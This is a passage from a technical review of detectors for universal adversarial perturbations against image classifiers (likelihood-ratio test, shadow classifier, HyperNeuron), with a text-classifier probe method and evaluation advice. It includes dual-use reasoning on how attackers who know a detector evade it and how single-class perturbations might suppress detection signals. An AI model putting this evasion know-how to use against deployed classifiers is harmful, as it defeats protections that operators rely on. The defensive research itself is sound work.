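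The formula can't be used directly, because nobody knows the true density of photographs. A photograph has too many values for anyone to learn how probable every combination is. Goel and Moulin therefore use a much simpler stand-in. They convert the image to greyscale and cut it into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, which makes 784 tiles for a 224 by 224 image. They then treat every tile as an independent draw from the same Gaussian distribution, with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The score of tile $x_i$ becomes $-\Sigma^{-1}(x_i - m)$, and the test statistic is

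$$T(x) = \max_t \sum_{i} \bar\delta_{t,i}^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}(x_i - m).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to variation that is common in photographs and more weight to variation that is rare. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so suppose two of them have a correlation of 0.98 and each has a brightness standard deviation of 50. Raising one pixel by 10 and lowering the other by 10 shifts the statistic by 2 standard deviations, while raising both by 10 shifts it by only 0.2. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test would detect the first change 64% of the time and the second only 7% of the time.

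Fine texture therefore gives this detector its strongest evidence, although people find it harder to see than blotches of colour. The evidence also accumulates over the image. With 784 independent pairs of pixels like these, even the weaker change would add up to a shift of 5.6 standard deviations. Real photographs provide less evidence because neighbouring tiles resemble each other and a slightly brighter photograph is not unusual.

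The defender first estimates $m$ and $\Sigma$ from images and averages the example patterns for each sink class. The defender then adjusts these values and the threshold by training the detector to separate clean images from perturbed ones, which can partly make up for the crude stand-in. For each sink class, Goel and Moulin computed 50 patterns on CIFAR-10 (budget 8), 10 on CIFAR-100 (budget 8) and two on ImageNet (budget 10).

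They compared their test with the rectifier-based detector and with an older detector that feeds an image's principal components, its main directions of variation, into a support vector machine. The table gives accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of clean and perturbed images. The ranges cover three networks for each dataset.

| Dataset | Likelihood-ratio test | Rectifier-based detector | Principal components |
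|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4–97.8% | 96.5–97.5% | 60–68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.7–98.6% | 94.9–96.6% | 58–67% |
| ImageNet | 95.3–98.1% | 94.0–97.9% | 50% |

The likelihood-ratio test was more accurate than the rectifier on six of the nine networks, but never by more than two points, and it was slightly less accurate on the other three. On ImageNet, its false-alarm and miss rates added up to between 3.8% and 9.4%. In Goel and Moulin's plots of detection at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%, both detectors caught a high share of perturbed images over a wide range of strengths, and on ImageNet the likelihood-ratio test was better at detecting weaker patterns.

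The detector based on principal components did no better than chance on ImageNet, although its developers had reported low error rates on photographs of faces. Goel and Moulin note that the earlier tests used patterns without a chosen sink class, which tend to push images into a few labels. A detector that does well on such a narrow set of patterns can still fail on a more varied one.

Their own test has a similar gap, because they held back images but don't describe holding back patterns. If the detector trained on the same patterns it later had to find, the table shows how well it recognises known patterns in new photographs, which is easier than detecting an attacker's new pattern. Akhtar and colleagues did test on new patterns.

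The clearest advantage of the likelihood-ratio test is that it needs little computation. With 1,000 sink classes, it needs about 53 million multiplications per image, a tiny fraction of what the rectifier needs. *Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), the journal version of the work, reports that the test runs at least 100 times faster than the rectifier. The test also needs no access to the classifier once it is running, although the defender needs the classifier, or a similar one, to compute the example patterns. Its known weakness is that patterns built with knowledge of the detector could evade it, as Goel (2022) found in *Locally optimal detection and randomization defenses against universal adversarial perturbations*.

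### Looking inside the network

A universal perturbation has to override the content of very different photographs, so it probably leaves a strong trace in the network's internal responses. Two detectors look for this trace.

A 2018 design compares the deployed network with a second one, called a shadow classifier. The two share the early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and differ only in the final layers, which turn the features into a label. The defender adds a universal perturbation to a set of images and records the wrong labels that the deployed network gives them. The defender then trains the shadow classifier to output these labels for both the perturbed images and the clean originals. The shadow classifier thus learns to predict the label that the deployed network would give an image if the perturbation were added.

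Suppose the pattern makes the deployed network classify most images as "parrot". For a clean photograph of a bus, the deployed network predicts "bus", but the shadow classifier predicts "parrot". When the pattern is present, both predict "parrot". Agreement therefore suggests an attack, and the detector measures it by the cosine similarity between the two classifiers' class probabilities, which is near 1 when they agree and near 0 when they favour different classes. The system rejects the image if the similarity is above 0.45.

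This detector takes little computation to train, because only the final layers change, and little to run, because the computationally heavy early layers run once. Its detection rates are modest. In tests on six ImageNet networks, it caught about 73% of perturbed images on average and 67% on the worst network. It caught about 70% when defending GoogLeNet against patterns computed on the other five networks, with a false-alarm rate of 6.5%. On CaffeNet, rejecting the flagged images cut the pattern's fooling ratio from 93.3% to 29.8%.

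Judging by its design, the detector would probably reject a clean photograph of a parrot, because both networks should predict "parrot". False alarms may therefore cluster in the few classes into which the pattern pushes other images, and the rate for those classes could be much higher than the 6.5% average. The detector is also likely to miss perturbed images that keep their original label, because the two networks still disagree about them. This limitation would matter most for a single-class pattern, which leaves most labels unchanged.

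The other internal detector, HyperNeuron, needs no second network. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues based it on the observation that universal perturbations push some of a network's internal responses well above their usual level (*Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, 2021). HyperNeuron checks one inner layer of the network. In an image network, such a layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, each of which responds to a particular kind of visual detail.

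1. It reduces each feature map to a single number, either the mean or the standard deviation of its values.
2. It compares that number with the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the same number over a set of trusted clean images. For feature map $j$ with value $A_j(x)$, the result is $z_j = (A_j(x)-\mu_j)/\sigma_j$.
3. It averages the highest few per cent of these values.
4. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, chosen so that a given share of clean images, such as 5%, would trigger it.

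Taking only the highest values matters because a pattern may strongly affect a small part of the layer and barely change the rest. Averaging over all the feature maps would dilute that signal.

Co and colleagues set the baseline for ResNet50 with 50,000 clean training images from ImageNet, and repeating this with ten different sets of images made no significant difference. Unlike the previous three detectors, this one does not train on perturbed images, but the defender still needs some to choose the layer. Co and colleagues attacked each of the network's 16 blocks with patterns of their own and kept the block and summary number that gave the best detection. The best choice was the mean at the first block of the third stage for patterns covering the whole image, and the standard deviation at the last block for visible patches.

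The paper tested five patterns with different sink classes at a budget of 10. The patterns sent 70.6% to 86.3% of images into their sink classes, and the detector's AUC ranged from 0.940 to 0.991. The paper labels these AUC values "best AUC", which suggests they come from the best layer for each pattern. A defender can't choose the layer after seeing the attack, so the AUC may be lower in practice.

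Co and colleagues describe a trade-off in which patterns that fool more images are also easier to detect. This broadly held for patterns without a sink class, where stronger patterns usually had a larger budget or came from a more direct attack. The trade-off did not appear among the five sink-class patterns, which all had the same budget. The most effective of these, aimed at "jigsaw puzzle", had the lowest detection AUC.

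Although the detector's AUC was above 0.94, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught only about 82% of the perturbed images that the network misclassified, averaged over the attacks that cover the whole image. The share of perturbed images misclassified without an alarm fell from 80.3% to 14.4%. Adding the second check, for patches, lowered this share slightly, to 13.5%.

The system also rejects some clean images. If these count as incorrect, ResNet50's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.13% to 72.91% with both checks in place. Selective feature regeneration, an earlier defence that repairs the network's internal features and always outputs a label, kept accuracy at 75.47%, but the attack still caused errors on 29.8% of images. This comparison somewhat favours HyperNeuron, because a detector can reject images that the network would have misclassified anyway, whereas even a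 perfect repair would leave ResNet50's ordinary error rate of 23.87%.

Speed is HyperNeuron's main strength. When processing 64 images at a time, ResNet50 alone took 1.18 milliseconds per image, and HyperNeuron's two checks together added 0.86 milliseconds. That is a 73% increase, but the total of about 2 milliseconds is still fast enough for live video.

The detector did even better when Co and colleagues used it on a narrower task, protecting a program that finds advertisements in screenshots of web pages. It reached an AUC above 0.99 even for very faint patterns. Web pages probably vary less than photographs, which would make an unusual response stand out more. Attackers who know how the detector works are a more serious problem, since they recovered about half of the original success rate on average.

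### Using a universal perturbation as a probe

A defender can also use a universal perturbation to detect attacks. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, computed one for their own text classifier and added it to incoming texts as a test. They were looking for attacks on single texts, in which an attacker replaces words until the classifier gives the wrong label, rather than universal attacks.

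Such an attacker usually changes as little as possible and stops once the label flips, so the altered text tends to lie just across the boundary between two labels, where another small change can flip the label again. Normal text tends to lie further from the boundary and keep its label after a small change.

For text, the method works on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents words. The defender runs the classifier twice, once on the original text and once with the universal perturbation added to the embeddings at half strength. If the two labels differ, the detector flags the text.

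The method needs neither the model's training data nor examples of attacks, so it is useful to an operator who received only the finished model. To compute the perturbation, Gao and colleagues took texts from an unrelated collection and adjusted their numerical representations until the model classified them with at least 85% confidence. They then searched for a single change of limited size that pushed most of these inputs to the same label. This requires full access to the model's weights.

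The method was tested on the language model BERT, using film reviews, news articles and three word-replacement attacks. Its accuracy ranged from 81.2% to 95.8% when the attacked texts included only successful attacks, and from 77.5% to 92.0% when they also included failed ones. It was more accurate than four competing detectors in 15 of 18 comparisons. The method doubles the computation, but the two runs can take place in parallel, so processing 1,500 texts took about 5% to 6% longer than running the classifier alone.

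Gao and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and readers can't always calculate it from the other results. For one set of film reviews, they report an accuracy of 84.1% and an F1 score of 72.6%. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. If the test set had contained equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, that accuracy would imply an F1 score of at least 81%. The numbers must therefore have been unequal, and without knowing the proportions, readers can't tell how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were misses.

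Using the same test against universal perturbations in images would be risky. The method flags inputs whose label changes under the probe, whereas the shadow classifier treats a change as a sign that the image is clean. Both can be right because a word-replacement attack leaves the text near a decision boundary, while a universal perturbation with a sink class can push an image far across one. Benz and colleagues found that networks assign such images to the sink class with high confidence. An image that already contains the attacker's pattern might therefore keep its label when the defender adds a similar one, while a clean image's label might change. The test would then pass attacked images and flag clean ones. Nobody seems to have checked this, so the method's results on text are weak evidence of whether it could detect universal perturbations in images.

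### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Few recent detectors were published with tests on universal perturbations. *SpaNN* (2025) reports tests of its detector on a universal attack with ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, but the attack uses a patch of 50 by 50 pixels that pushes images towards the label "electric guitar". A patch covers only one area and can change the pixels there without a tight limit. Detecting one is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and HyperNeuron needed different layers for the two kinds of attack.

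*A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) describes a system that identifies how a transmitter encodes its data and refuses to classify suspicious signals. Under attack, its accuracy was about 20% higher than the undefended network's over a wide range of perturbation strengths, even though the attacker built the perturbations with full knowledge of the system. The researchers compare only accuracy, so the result can't be compared directly with the detection and false-alarm rates of the image detectors.

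General-purpose detectors are more common, but none of the attacks listed for four recent ones is a universal perturbation. The four detectors are described in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026), *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), and *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In the last title, "universal" describes the detector, which is meant to work against many kinds of attack.

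### Matching the detector to the system

The choice of detector depends partly on what should happen after an alarm. A moderation service can send a suspicious image to a person, so it can use a detector that rejects images. A vehicle that must identify a road sign immediately may need a label even after an alarm, and of the five methods only the rectifier is built to correct the image. However, the rectifier could require too much computation for such a vehicle. An operator could reduce the average computation per image by running the likelihood-ratio test on every image and the rectifier only on images the test flags, but nobody has tested this combination.

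The choice also depends on the operator's access to the model. HyperNeuron suits an operator who runs the model and can read its inner layers. If the model's supplier returns only labels, the operator can still use the likelihood-ratio test or the rectifier-based detector to examine images before sending them. The operator would have to compute the example patterns on a similar network, and the results for GoogLeNet's defence show how much that can weaken protection. For ordinary universal perturbations, the shadow classifier is hard to recommend over HyperNeuron, since it also needs the inner layers and caught fewer perturbed images at a similar false-alarm rate. This comparison is only rough because the two detectors were tested on different patterns.

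All of these detectors check each input separately, but a universal perturbation repeats across images, so an operator can count alarms over several images. Suppose a detector catches 82% of perturbed images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which are roughly HyperNeuron's rates. If the operator reacts only when at least four of ten images trigger an alarm, about 0.1% of clean batches will cause a false alarm and more than 99.9% of perturbed batches will be caught. This assumes that errors on different images are independent, so the operator should sample images from different scenes and set the alarm threshold using clean footage from the same camera.

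The rates in the table come from experiments published between 2017 and 2023, on networks that are now old and against the attacks of the time. None of the five papers tested a single-class pattern. The rates are useful for comparing the designs, but they don't predict how often a detector would catch a new attack on a current model.

| Detector | Access needed | Training data | Reported rates | Known weakness |
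|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier and frequency test (Akhtar and colleagues) | Full access to the classifier, or a similar one, for training; images only in use | Clean images, 20 real patterns and 230 synthetic ones | Accuracy 81.2–98.6%; no separate false-alarm rate | High computing cost; can do poorly on a different kind of pattern; relies partly on secrecy |
| Likelihood-ratio test (Goel and Moulin) | Full access to the classifier, or a similar one, to compute patterns; images only in use | Clean images and example patterns for each sink class | Accuracy 94.7–98.6%; detection at 5% false alarms shown only as curves | Possibly tested on patterns used in training; attackers who know the detector can evade it |
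| Shadow classifier (2018) | Inner layers of the classifier | Clean images and a universal perturbation of the classifier | About 70% detection at 6.5% false alarms on GoogLeNet | Low detection rate; false alarms may cluster in a few classes |
| HyperNeuron (Co and colleagues) | Inner layers of the classifier | Clean images for the baseline; the defender's own patterns to choose the layer | AUC 0.94–0.99 for sink-class patterns; about 82% of would-be errors caught with the threshold set for 5% false alarms | Attackers who know the detector recover about half of their success |
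| Universal perturbation as a probe (Gao and colleagues) | Full access to the text model | Unrelated texts; no training data or attack examples | Accuracy 77.5–95.8% on word-replacement attacks; no false-alarm rate | Not tested on universal perturbations or images |

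## Judging whether a single-class perturbation is harder to detect

No published study appears to have run an automatic detector on single-class universal perturbations, so their detectability has to be inferred from what each detector measures. A detector that responds to the pattern itself should do about as well as it does against an ordinary universal perturbation, but one that responds to the disruption the pattern causes inside the network may have little to detect on most images.

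### Pattern signals and damage signals

A pattern signal is a trace that the added pixels leave whether or not the network's label changes. Pixel values and frequency content carry such signals, and so does the network's first layer. In a convolutional network, this layer multiplies small patches of the image by fixed weights $W$ and adds up the results, so for any image $x$ and pattern $\delta$,

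$$W*(x+\delta) - W*x = W*\delta.$$

The pattern shifts the first layer's raw output by the same amount whether the image shows an aircraft or a frog, except at pixels that hit the ends of the 0 to 255 scale. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) shows first-layer outputs of VGG-16 in which universal patterns are plainly visible across much of the image. It also proves that the total size of a filter's weights limits how far a pattern can shift the filter's output, so a defender can work out which filters to monitor without knowing which class is under attack.

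A damage signal appears only where the pattern disturbs the way the network processes the image. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (Katzir, 2018) describes a detector that uses such a signal. It builds a nearest-neighbour classifier for each layer from that layer's responses to normal images, so every layer gives its own label to an input. The detector then looks for label changes between layers that would be unusual in a clean image. It reached an AUC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10.

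Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured damage by how concentrated a layer's responses are. They converted the responses of a layer's neurons into shares $p(k)$ that add up to 1, and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p(k)\ln p(k).$$

The entropy of four neurons' responses is 1.39 if they respond equally and 0.17 if one has 97% of the total and the others 1% each. Sun and colleagues added all-class patterns with a sink class to images on seven networks. Clean and perturbed images had similar entropy in shallow layers. Some perturbed images had lower entropy in the middle layers, and the two groups separated clearly in deep layers. The difference averaged 16.7%. They used the finding to retrain networks, not to build a detector, but it shows in which layers the damage becomes measurable.

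The table sorts the main signals this way. The last column is a prediction from how each signal works, since nobody has measured it.

| Signal | Depends on | Expected on other classes' images that keep their label |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels or frequencies (likelihood-ratio test, rectifier-based detector) | Pattern | About as strong as on the attacked class |
| First-layer responses | Pattern | Same shift as on the attacked class |
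| Unusually strong inner responses (HyperNeuron) | Both, depending on the layer | Weaker in deeper layers |
| Low entropy in deep layers (Sun and colleagues) | Damage | Weak |
| Label changes between layers (Katzir) | Damage | Weak or absent |
| Agreement with a shadow classifier | Damage | Absent |
| Abnormal heatmaps | Damage | Weak |

### Why detection could be harder

If a pattern leaves the label of a frog photograph unchanged, the layers may all continue to label it a frog, and Katzir's detector would have no basis for flagging it. An attacker who preserves the labels of the other classes therefore also suppresses signs of damage in nearly all the images, without needing to know anything about the detector.

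SingleADV also keeps the heatmaps close to normal. Abdukhamidov and colleagues found that its pattern had little effect on the network's confidence in its labels for other classes, with the smallest effect when they trained it against the CAM and Grad heatmap programs. A monitor that relied on heatmaps or falling confidence could miss such an attack.

Detectors that learn from examples have another problem, because their examples come from all-class attacks. Akhtar and colleagues used only patterns that changed at least 80% of labels, which excludes selective patterns. Single-class patterns may also have a different texture. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang and colleagues observe that their patterns for VGG networks look like random noise. All-class patterns with a sink class tend to contain shapes that resemble it, such as traces of sea lions when the sink class is "sea lion". *On Detecting Adversarial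 Perturbations* (2017) pointed out that a network can have many universal perturbations with little in common, so a detector trained on some of them may not recognise others.

Borkar and colleagues' experiments show that a learned defence can handle unfamiliar patterns badly. They tested the rectifier of Akhtar and colleagues, without its detector, on CaffeNet against three kinds of universal attack that its training had not included. Their score, which Akhtar and colleagues also used, is the share of its clean accuracy that the network keeps when half the images are perturbed. Against one attack, the rectifier raised the score from 0.645 without a defence to 0.729. Against the other two, it lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.660 and from 0.815 to 0.732. These scores measure repair, not detection, but the detector examines what the rectifier removes, so a rectifier that removes the wrong thing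 could mislead it.

### Why it might be no harder

The likelihood-ratio test gives the cleanest counterargument. Its match between an image and the average example pattern $\bar\delta_t$ is linear in the pixel values, so adding a pattern $\delta$ shifts it by

$$\sum_i \bar\delta_{t,i}^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta_i,$$

which doesn't contain the image at all. The detection rate can still differ between classes, since clean photographs of grass and sky start from different values, but it has no direct connection with whether the network mislabels the image. What matters is how closely the attacker's pattern resembles the examples. If a single-class pattern has little in common with any $\bar\delta_t$, the shift is close to zero and the test misses it on every class, including the attacked one.

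A larger budget makes a perturbation easier for such a detector to catch. Suppose a pattern with a budget of 10 shifts the test statistic by two standard deviations. If the statistic is normally distributed, the detection rate is 64% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Scaling the same pattern to 15, the budget that Zhang and colleagues used for single-class attacks on ImageNet, would shift the statistic by three standard deviations and raise detection to 91%. At SingleADV's budget of 7, detection would drop to 40%. The argument from larger budgets therefore applies only to some single-class attacks.

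Akhtar and colleagues likewise say that their detector finds stronger perturbations more easily. Borkar and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this, although the full defence, with rectifier and detector together, fell from a score of 0.952 to 0.604 on CaffeNet when the budget rose from 10 to 15. Most likely, the detector still flagged most of the perturbed images but the rectifier could no longer repair them. If the detector had missed every perturbed image, the score would have been about 0.543, the same as with no defence. The actual score was almost equal to the 0.603 that the rectifier achieved by cleaning every image. An operator who only needs an alarm might therefore do better against single-class patterns at a budget of 15 than the score of 0.604 suggests.

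Single-class patterns may also contain the fine texture that gives the likelihood-ratio test its strongest evidence. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues attribute the power of small universal patterns to networks' sensitivity to high frequencies, and single-class patterns probably rely on the same sensitivity.

Finally, the published attacks are not selective enough to remove the damage signals. They also affect many images of the other classes, and a damage detector could pick up that spillover.

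### Must a selective pattern dominate less?

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, provide the best evidence on how universal patterns override photographs. They fed a network an image $a$, a second input $b$, and the sum of the two, $c$, and recorded the full list of logits each time. They then asked which input's logits $L$ the sum's logits resembled more, using the Pearson correlation

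$$r_{a,c} = \frac{\text{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\,\sigma_{L_c}}$$

and the same formula for $b$. They first checked the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs with VGG19. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the higher correlation identified the right one 96% of the time.

When Zhang and colleagues added a universal pattern with the sink class "sea lion" to a photograph, the photograph's correlation with the sum fell to nearly zero, below the pattern's. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, far larger than the pattern's budget of 10, left the photograph's correlation at 0.91. They conclude that the pattern contains features of its own and that the image behaves like noise to it. A universal pattern without a sink class also had a higher correlation than the photograph, but by a smaller margin.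 With perturbations fitted to a single image, the photograph's correlation stayed higher than the perturbation's, even though the network mislabelled the image.

A single-class pattern cannot dominate in this way on images of the other classes, at least where those images keep their labels. An experiment in the same paper supports this. Zhang and colleagues found that all-class patterns worked nearly as well when built on unrelated photographs as when built on the network's own training images, so the content of the images hardly mattered. A single-class pattern has to depend on content, because content determines which images the network misclassifies.

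The pattern may not need to dominate on the attacked class. A hypothetical pattern could lower the "aircraft" logit by a fixed amount on every image and change nothing else. Images of frogs and trucks would keep their labels, because "aircraft" wasn't their highest logit, while images of aircraft would lose theirs. Only one logit in 1,000 would change, so the correlation with the clean photograph's logits would stay close to 1 for every class. Real networks don't separate logits this neatly, as the spillover shows. Still, the example means that a pattern doesn't need strong features of its own to be selective, and a detector that relies on those features might miss even successful attacks.

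Leaving other classes unaffected is much harder when the attacker chooses a sink class, because raising that class's logit affects every image. Benz and colleagues varied the margin by which they trained the perturbation to put the sink class ahead. A larger margin raised success on the attacked class up to a plateau, but the share of other images classified as the sink class kept growing almost linearly. Making the sink class more dominant therefore made the attack less selective. Damage signals are likely to be strongest for sink-class attacks and weakest for attacks that only push images out of their own class.

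This also limits how far the entropy result applies. Sun and colleagues built the patterns for their layer analysis with a method that Zhang and colleagues designed to produce dominant features, so the low entropy may come partly from that method. They found similar effects with four other attacks, but those also aimed to push images of every class toward a sink class. Measuring entropy and the two correlations separately for attacked and other classes would show how dominant a selective pattern remains.

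### Averaging many images

A universal perturbation uses the same pattern on every input, and this repetition remains a weakness even when the perturbation affects only one class. The calculations here and under the next heading are new illustrations, not published results.

Take $N$ perturbed images and average them pixel by pixel. If the content of a pixel varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 60, the variation left in the average is $60/\sqrt{N}$, while a pattern that moves every pixel by 10 stays at 10. The two are equal when

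$$\frac{60}{\sqrt{N}} = 10, \qquad N = 36.$$

This takes 16 images with a budget of 15 and about 74 with a budget of 7. The calculation doesn't depend on the class of the images, so a single-class pattern emerges after the same number of images as an all-class pattern of the same size.

In an average of 36 images, the pattern would still be hard to see in any single pixel. Comparing two separate averages of 36 images each works better because whatever they share shows up across thousands of pixels. Once the usual average for that source is subtracted from each, their correlation should be about 0.5 if the pattern is present and about zero if it isn't.

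The calculation assumes that the images show unrelated scenes, that the operator has a clean average from the same source, and that the pattern uses its full budget at the same position in every image. Each assumption can fail:

- Thirty-six frames of the same street count as little more than one image, because the content doesn't change enough to average out.
- A logo, a timestamp or dirt on the lens also repeats, and will cause a false alarm unless the clean average contains it.
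- If random shifts or crops move a fine-textured pattern around, it averages out as fast as the content does, and more images don't help. An operator should average the images as they arrive, before any cropping or resizing of the system's own.
- If the attacker alternates among $K$ unrelated patterns, their average has a typical size of $10/\sqrt{K}$ and the operator needs $36K$ images. Four patterns would take 144.
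- If only half the images carry the pattern, it shrinks to 5 in the average, which also takes 144 images.

Averaging also says nothing about which image is dangerous. It can only tell the operator that something is being added to the stream.

### Pooling alarms

Counting flags over several images also exploits the repetition, but how much it helps depends on what the detector responds to. Suppose a detector flags 60% of images with the property it responds to and 5% of clean images. If every perturbed image has that property, a batch of 50 perturbed images will produce 30 flags on average, compared with 2.5 for a clean batch. An operator who reacts to ten or more flags would catch almost every perturbed batch and react to about 0.02% of clean ones.

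Now suppose that the detector depends entirely on damage and the attack is perfectly selective, so only one class in 1,000 triggers it. A batch of 50 contains an average of 0.05 images of that class. The expected number of flags is

$$50 \times (0.001 \times 0.60 + 0.999 \times 0.05) \approx 2.53,$$

and the advantage has vanished. The table shows how many images an operator would need for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the attack, assuming equally common classes and independent errors.

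| What triggers the detector | Flags expected in 50 images | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern, in every image | 30 | 4 |
| Changed labels, with 16% of other images affected | 6.9 | about 55 |
| The attacked class only, one of 43 | 3.1 | about 1,900 |
| The attacked class only, one of 1,000 | 2.53 | about 975,000 |

The second row uses the average share of other images that Benz and colleagues' ImageNet patterns sent into the sink class. It describes the published attacks better than the last row does, and a damage detector is still quite usable in that case. The last row is the case an attacker would like to reach. It is also optimistic for the operator, who would have to know the detector's false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

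Counting flags separately for each predicted label recovers some of the detection power lost when an attack affects only one class. If the attack sends every aircraft into one sink class, about half the images with that label will be aircraft, and the detector will flag about 33% of the images with that label instead of 5%. After correcting for monitoring 1,000 labels at once, the operator would need about 34 images with the sink label to detect the attack, which means a stream of about 17,000 images. Counting by label does not work if the misclassified images are spread over many labels.

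### The missing experiment

In the closest thing to a direct test, Abdukhamidov and colleagues cleaned perturbed images before classifying them. Combining simple steps, such as smoothing the image and reducing the number of colour levels, made SingleADV less effective. However, these experiments don't show how often a program would flag the perturbation.

A direct test needs single-class and all-class patterns that differ in selectivity and in as little else as possible. The best control is a pattern trained by the same procedure, on the same network and for the same attacked class, but without the protection for the other classes. Zhang and colleagues already made both kinds on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 10, so a first version of the experiment would take little work. The full version should add ordinary all-class patterns, with and without a sink class, and repeat everything at budgets of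 7, 10 and 15. It should also report each pattern's Euclidean norm and frequency content, since two patterns with the same budget can differ in both. The class-wise patterns of Gupta and colleagues could add a comparison that doesn't depend on one training procedure.

The detectors should include at least one that relies on the pattern and one that relies on damage. Each learned detector needs two versions, one trained only on all-class patterns and one trained on single-class patterns as well, with new patterns held back for the test. Comparing the versions would show whether single-class patterns are hard to detect or just unfamiliar. Recent work on other attacks suggests that unfamiliarity can matter a little or a lot. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* was trained on one attack, PGD, and still performed well on four others.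 Zhang and colleagues trained their detector, which uses pre-trained encoders, on the FGSM attack. Its accuracy averaged 99.80% on similar attacks, but on a less similar one, TIPIM, its average F1 score across clean and attacked images was only 84.39%.

The detection threshold has to be set using clean images alone, as in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which chooses a threshold that gives a 2% false-alarm rate on clean development images and keeps it unchanged for new datasets and attacks. A test of single-class perturbations should also report false alarms by class, because a detector that often flags clean aircraft would otherwise seem good at catching perturbed ones.

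Evaluations should report detection rates for four groups: images of the attacked class whose predicted label changed, images of that class whose predicted label didn't, and the same two groups for the other classes. A detector that relies on the perturbation's pattern should have similar rates in all four, while one that relies on the perturbation's effect on the classifier should do well only where predicted labels changed. An overall average would hide this difference because, when an attack targets one ImageNet class, 99.9% of the images belong to the others.

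Small classes make some of these rates imprecise. With ImageNet's 50 test images per class, a measured detection rate of 60% on one attacked class has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Testing twenty attacked classes would reduce that to about 1.5 points if the images were independent, but images that share a pattern aren't fully independent, so precision also depends on the number of patterns. If a detector flagged the protected and unprotected patterns equally often on the same images, selectivity would not have helped the attacker evade that detector. If the rates differed only on other classes' images that kept their labels, the single-class attack would be harder to detect in a stream of images, but no harder to detect on the images it was built to change.

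## Testing a detector before relying on it

An operator who can't wait for that experiment has to test a candidate detector on the system it will protect. The steps should be done in order, because a mistake in an early one distorts every later figure. The operator should first set the false-alarm rate, then measure detection on patterns, networks and attacks that were not used to develop the detector. The next steps are to break down the results by class and by effect on the prediction, repeat the test on images that have gone through ordinary processing, and attack the detector itself.

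### Fix the false-alarm rate

Suppose a detector catches 95% of perturbed images and flags 1% of clean ones, and one image in 10,000 carries a perturbation. A million images then include 100 perturbed ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean images, so the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

A person checking the alarms would look at about 106 images for each real attack. Catching every perturbed image would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks to only 0.99%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) likewise concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of systems that detect computer break-ins.

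For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could flag only about one clean image in 10,500. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit takes a test on about 31,500 clean images with no false alarms. Published tests are much smaller. Yang and colleagues describe the data split for their detector, FeatureLens, in two ways, one implying 600 clean test images per attack and the other 1,000. A detector that raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean images could still flag 0.3% of clean images in general.

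A compromised camera is a different case because the attacker adds the pattern to every image it sends. Every alarm from that camera is then true, but compromised cameras are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 is compromised, and the operator reacts when at least five of ten images trigger the detector. A clean camera would reach that number by chance in about one batch in 40 million, while a compromised one would almost always reach it. Pooling alarms therefore overcomes the base-rate problem if errors on different images are roughly independent. A service that receives single images from many strangers can't rely on pooling, so it needs the very low false-alarm rate.

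The clean images used to set the alarm threshold should not have been used in training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, held back such images and set a separate threshold for each predicted class, aiming for 5% false alarms. On new clean images from the same three datasets, the false alarm rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%. Lower rates need more data, since at a 1% rate a class needs about 100 calibration images before even one is expected to lie above the threshold.

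A high AUC is not enough reason to rely on a detector, which may still raise too many false alarms. *Dual-Domain Adaptive Input Perturbation Sensitivity for Adversarial Example Detection* (Yue, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called MSIS, which adds random noise to an image and records how much the network's output changes. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its AUC against three common attacks was between 97.0% and 97.8%. But when set to catch 95% of the perturbed images, it also flagged 7.8% to 13.5% of the clean ones. Yue and colleagues say that this rules it out for safety-critical systems that need very few false alarms. If one image in 10,000 were perturbed, only about one alarm in 800 would be correct, even at the lower false alarm rate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends that every paper report at least the detection rate at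 a 1% false alarm rate.

### Hold out patterns, networks and attack methods

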